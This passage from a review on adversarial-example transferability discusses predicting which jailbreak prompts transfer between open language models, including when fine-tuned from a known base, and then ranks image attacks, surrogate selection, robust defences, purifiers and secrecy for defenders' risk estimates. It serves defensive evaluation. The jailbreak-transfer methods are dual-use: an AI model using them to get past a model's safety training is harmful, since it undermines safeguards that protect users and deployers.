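Wertheizer and colleagues also trained models to represent harmful prompts less like another model did, and transfer to one of them, Mistral, fell from 36% to 1.1%. The same training pushed the models towards refusing, so the result doesn't show that lower similarity alone was enough to reduce transfer.

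Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, come closer to ranking individual examples. They ran 10,329 existing jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and collected ten answers to each prompt. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. They measured a prompt's strength on one model by its average score, and counted it as successful on another model if its best score there was at least 0.5.

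They then measured how well a prompt's strength on the first model predicted its success on the victim. They used AUROC, the probability that a random prompt that succeeds on the victim was stronger on the first model than a random prompt that fails. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and found the 100 nearest neighbours of every prompt in its internal representation. Two models' similarity is

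neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in either model

Ranking prompts by strength worked better when the models were more similar, and this relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. No highly similar pair gave a poor ranking, which is a reason to trust rankings from similar models. Some dissimilar pairs also gave good rankings, so low similarity isn't a good reason to reject one.

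A prompt's strength on a single language model predicted transfer better than an adversarial image's success on the surrogate that generated it, probably because nobody had optimised the prompts against that language model, which was in effect a scoring surrogate. The prompts also came from 33 jailbreak strategies, and it is easier to distinguish a strategy that often works from one that rarely does than to rank prompts of the same kind.

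Counting success within ten attempts also overstates the chances of an attacker who has only one. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of reaching the threshold, at least one of ten will reach it 65% of the time. A ranking that predicts success within ten attempts may be less accurate at predicting success on a single attempt.

*One Leak Away* (2025) tests predictions of whether individual prompts will transfer when the attacker knows which pretrained model the victim was fine-tuned from. The method trains a simple classifier on the pretrained model's internal representations of prompts, using several fine-tuned versions of the model to learn which prompts transfer. The classifier then predicts which prompts will work on a fine-tuned version not used in training. For versions of Llama2-7b-chat, accuracy was about 75% or higher with representations from the 15th layer onwards. How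 useful that is depends on how many prompts transfer, because if three quarters of them failed, always predicting failure would be 75% accurate.

Even the newest of these experiments used fairly old open models, such as Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The correlations may not hold for the far more capable models of 2026, which may also have separate filters that check prompts and answers. An attacker would then have to predict the behaviour of the whole system, as with face detectors.

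## How can a defender use these predictions to estimate risk?

The owner of a system can test an adversarial example on it instead of predicting the result, but they still have to guess which examples an attacker would send. An attacker will probably send only a few selected examples, so Levy and colleagues recommend reporting transferability at k, the success rate of the k highest-ranked examples, rather than the average success rate over a test set.

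### Two models with the same average

Suppose a company has to choose between two classifiers, A and B. It makes 1,000 adversarial examples on one surrogate, ranks them by HET and runs them all on both classifiers. The top 50 are the same examples for both, because HET doesn't depend on the victim. The results are invented.

| Examples | Fool A | Fool B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
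| Top 50 by HET | 45 (90%) | 15 (30%) |
| Other 950 | 155 (16%) | 185 (19%) |

The average gives the company no reason to prefer either model. But if the owner notices half of all failed attempts and attempts are independent, an attacker who uses the top 50 has a 95% chance of succeeding against A before being detected, and a 46% chance against B. An attacker who picks at random has a 33% chance against either model.

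Measured averages can also hide differences. In Levy and colleagues' main tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had similar transfer rates without ranking, but the rates for the top-ranked 5% differed by 14 percentage points.

B may not be safer than A against every attacker. It has as many weaknesses as A, but the company's scoring surrogates don't share them. An attacker whose surrogates were more like B might identify many more of the working examples among the 200, and a perfect ranking would fill the top 50 with working examples. The company can get a more pessimistic estimate by scoring the examples on models with B's architecture and training data. It could also report the result of the best possible ranking as an upper limit, which takes no extra work once it has tested every example.

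The size of the test also matters. With 45 successes out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for A runs from about 79% to 96%. An attacker may also have far more images than the company tested. One who needs ten examples and has 100,000 candidates will use the top 0.01%, and a test with 1,000 examples is too small to measure the success rate in that group.

Transferability at k overstates the risk from an attacker who can't choose the input. Because transfer depends heavily on the original image, Katzir and Elovici recommend measuring it separately for each example. A hospital worried about tampering with a particular patient's scan could make several perturbations of each scan, use HET to choose one, and report how often the chosen perturbation works.

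### Choosing surrogates by similarity

A defender can't test every surrogate an attacker might use. Cox and Bunzel turn their advice to mix similar and dissimilar surrogates into a procedure for testing a model before release:

1. Measure the CKA similarity between the model and each candidate surrogate.
2. Choose at least one very similar surrogate (CKA of about 0.55 or more) and at least one dissimilar one (about 0.35 or less). Use more than two surrogates in total, and preferably five or more.
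3. Make adversarial examples on each surrogate and test them on the model.
4. Use regression to estimate the risk of transfer.

Cox and Bunzel based the thresholds on the convolutional networks that Klause and Bunzel compared, whose similarity scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.57. Very few of those pairs would pass the upper threshold. They advise defenders to adjust both thresholds to their own field.

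The last step is the least developed. Cox and Bunzel don't give a regression formula or calculate a risk figure for any model. The only test supporting the method is of Klause and Bunzel's decision tree, which predicts transfer rates. For targeted black-box attacks, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the true rate, compared with about 23% for always guessing the average. For untargeted ones, 74% of its predictions were that close.

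But for PGD and FGSM, the attacks most relevant here, only 4% of targeted and 1% of untargeted predictions were that close. Always guessing the average would have given a smaller squared error. The better results may not carry over to a new model either. Klause and Bunzel held out a random fifth of their data, so the training data almost certainly included every network in other pairs, but it would include no pairs with a defender's new model.

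Testing with varied surrogates is a sensible precaution, but the defender has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose the 5% of examples ranked most likely to transfer succeed 90% of the time when the surrogate is similar to the target and 30% when it is dissimilar. If the defender thinks that one attacker in five has a similar surrogate and the rest have dissimilar ones, the average risk is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%. Nobody has good data on how many attackers have a similar surrogate, so the defender should report both success rates along with the average.

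A defender has the victim's gradients, so they can choose surrogates by gradient alignment instead of CKA. The evidence for gradient alignment is stronger.

### Robust models as victims and surrogates

The choice of surrogate is especially important for a robust model. The most common way to make one is adversarial training, which replaces the ordinary training goal with

minimise over the model's parameters: the average of max J(x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

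The model learns from the most harmful perturbation that the training procedure can find for each image, within a chosen budget.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested nine attacks on defended and undefended models. Most earlier evaluations had made examples only on undefended surrogates. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack made on an undefended surrogate raised the error rate by 4.61 percentage points, while the best attack made on a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19 points, 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, letting the attacker choose either kind of surrogate multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 2.15.

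These ratios apply only to the errors that the attack adds. Defended models also misclassify some unaltered images, so the total error rate rose from 17% to 29% on CIFAR-10 and from 32% to 36% on ImageNet. Even so, an owner who tests a robust model only with ordinary surrogates will miss most of the damage from transfer attacks.

More robust surrogates didn't reliably produce adversarial examples that transferred better. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their resistance to direct attack and picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking. They used these ten models as surrogates to make adversarial examples, then tested the examples on the other defended models. For each attack, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its success was between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to be statistically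 significant, so a moderate link is still possible.

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found that attacks from robust surrogates transferred better to all victims, including ordinary ones, but Fenaux and colleagues found that they transferred much worse to ordinary victims. The table shows the victims' average accuracy on ImageNet under attack, so lower numbers mean more transfer. The robust surrogate in the Fenaux column is the one with median robustness.

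| Surrogate | Victim | Fenaux and colleagues | Awad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 43% | 33% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 68% | 27% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 70% | 48% |
| Robust | Robust | 67% | 13% |

In each study, robust surrogates work better against robust victims, though the difference is small in the Fenaux column. The results for ordinary victims differ, probably mainly because Fenaux and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 4/255 and Awad and colleagues used 16/255.

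Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a model rely on features that people would also recognise. In their example of an ostrich image, the pixels that influenced the adversarially trained network's decision were mainly on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary network relied more on feather texture and the background. An attack on the adversarially trained network therefore has to disrupt features that many models use. A perturbation budget of 16/255 may be large enough to do this, but 4/255 may not be.

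*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, PGD examples made on a robust Swin transformer fooled four ordinary ImageNet models 79% of the time on average. With a budget of 4/255, examples made on a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 6% of the time. The surrogate also changed between these tests, so the budget may not explain the whole difference.

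Other design differences also affect the results. Awad and colleagues used a single attack, four small architectures as surrogates and mostly larger models as victims. They trained their robust models to resist perturbations of only 2/255, an eighth of the attack's budget, so those victims were hardly robust in this test. They also included images that the victims misclassified before the attack. Their robust models classified only 50% to 72% of unaltered images correctly, so some of the errors behind the 13% figure were not caused by transfer.

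### Defences that share weak spots

Robust surrogates probably work against robust victims because similar defences leave similar weaknesses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested this by recording, for every pixel value, whether raising it would noticeably increase a model's loss (+1), noticeably reduce it (−1) or do neither (0). The cosine similarity between two models' records was near zero if either model was an ordinary classifier, but always positive if both were robust, even when their architectures differed.

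Transfer followed the same pattern, though the rates were low. At a budget of 4/255, PGD examples made on one robust classifier fooled another 5.8% of the time on average, roughly a fifth of the success rate of a direct attack. Shared weaknesses were more serious in vision-language models with robust vision backbones. Images made on one such backbone, FARE, caused wrong answers with another, SimCLIP, 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.8% for a direct attack on SimCLIP. Images made on the ordinary version of the backbone never caused wrong answers with SimCLIP.

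Purifiers, which try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier, were the family at greatest risk. Some blur or compress the image, while others reconstruct it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Wang, Zheng and colleagues made adversarial examples using one simple diffusion purifier and tested them on eight others. Between 58% and 96% of the examples worked, depending on the purifier. Keeping the purifier secret therefore gives little protection. However, the attacker had full access to the classifier, which was the same ResNet-50 in every test, and an attacker who also had to guess the classifier would probably do worse.

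The surrogate used to generate the examples had to be a strong purifier. Examples generated with simple blurring filters worked at least 99% of the time on other blurring filters, but only 7% to 16% of the time on four of the five diffusion purifiers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues explain that a weak purifier leaves many pixels open to attack, so the perturbation may depend on pixels that a stronger purifier cleans.

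They didn't score or rank finished examples, but their results suggest how to choose scoring surrogates:

- If the victim uses a known type of defence, the scoring surrogates should use it too. Ordinary models are likely to be poor judges of what will fool a robust one, since their sensitive pixels are so different.
- A weak defence is a poor scoring surrogate if nearly every example beats it. The blurring filters failed on 94% to 96% of the examples made through the diffusion purifier, so they could hardly have distinguished good examples from bad ones.
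- If the defender doesn't know which defence an attacker will expect, the scoring set should cover several families. Ten models from one family may all make the same mistake.

The last suggestion is the least certain, because Wang, Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether examples transfer between families, such as from adversarially trained classifiers to purifiers.

### What to do about a high score

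An owner who finds a high transferability at k should first do more testing, because the result depends heavily on the test conditions. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' experiments with ordinary classifiers, the success rate of the best transfer attack fell from 72% to 14% when they reduced the perturbation budget from 16/255 to 4/255. An owner who tested with the larger budget might spend money defending against changes that people would notice anyway. Testing a robust model only with ordinary surrogates might also miss a real threat. The owner should also look at which images rank highest. If they are mostly of one kind, having people review those images might cost less than changing the model.

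Retraining has the most evidence behind it. In Fenaux and colleagues' experiments, the most effective attack on undefended CIFAR-10 models raised their error rate to 98%, while the most effective attack on defended models raised theirs to 29%. On ImageNet, the error rates were 71% and 36%. The defended models also made more errors on unaltered images (12% versus 6% on CIFAR-10, and 28% versus 24% on ImageNet). The experiments compared different models rather than the same models before and after retraining, but Chen and colleagues' earlier test of ensemble adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also found a large drop in transfer.

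None of these experiments measured transferability at k on robust models, and it could be high even when the average transfer rate is low. The 4.61 points of added error on defended CIFAR-10 models are at least 5% of the images those models had classified correctly, so an attacker with a perfect ranking could still have a top 5% that always worked. An owner who retrains a model should then repeat the ranking test with robust surrogates.

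Using several defences helps only if they have different weaknesses. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) explains that a group of models that vote can resist an adversarial example if it fools only some of them, but an attacker may fool the whole group by attacking the member whose examples transfer best. Switching randomly between defences has a similar problem. If an owner had chosen at random among the eight purifiers, the examples that Wang, Zheng and colleagues made would have worked 79% of the time on average. Always using the strongest purifier would have reduced this to 58%. They recommend designing defences with different sensitive regions but haven't built or tested any.

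The remaining option is to disclose less about the model. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate how much an owner gains by hiding whether a model is defended. The table shows the victim's error rate on ImageNet under the VNI-FGSM attack.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended victim | Defended victim |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

The attacker does best by matching the owner's choice. If the owner announces that the model is defended, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. If the owner instead secretly uses an undefended model with probability q, the attacker can't be sure of matching it. The best q makes both surrogates equally effective:

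58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 21.5% and an error rate of 36.07%, so secrecy lowers the owner's error rate by 0.34 percentage points. Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for nine attacks on both image collections. Openness raised the error rate by 0.02 to 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 cases and did not change it in the other seven. They conclude that transparency can harm security, but the harm here is very small. An owner who followed the strategy would gain more from the undefended model's better accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, about 0.9 points when nobody was attacking.

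A model's backbone and pretraining may be more worth hiding than the fact that it is defended. In the deepfake-detector experiment, using a surrogate with the victim's exact backbone or pretraining raised transfer by up to 22 percentage points. An owner could therefore announce that a model is defended without naming the network it was built from. An attacker could still learn something about the model, since Maho and colleagues could estimate a victim's similarity to their own models from its labels on 200 ordinary photographs. The owner should still measure transferability at k with surrogates that share the model's backbone and training data, in case an attacker identifies them.
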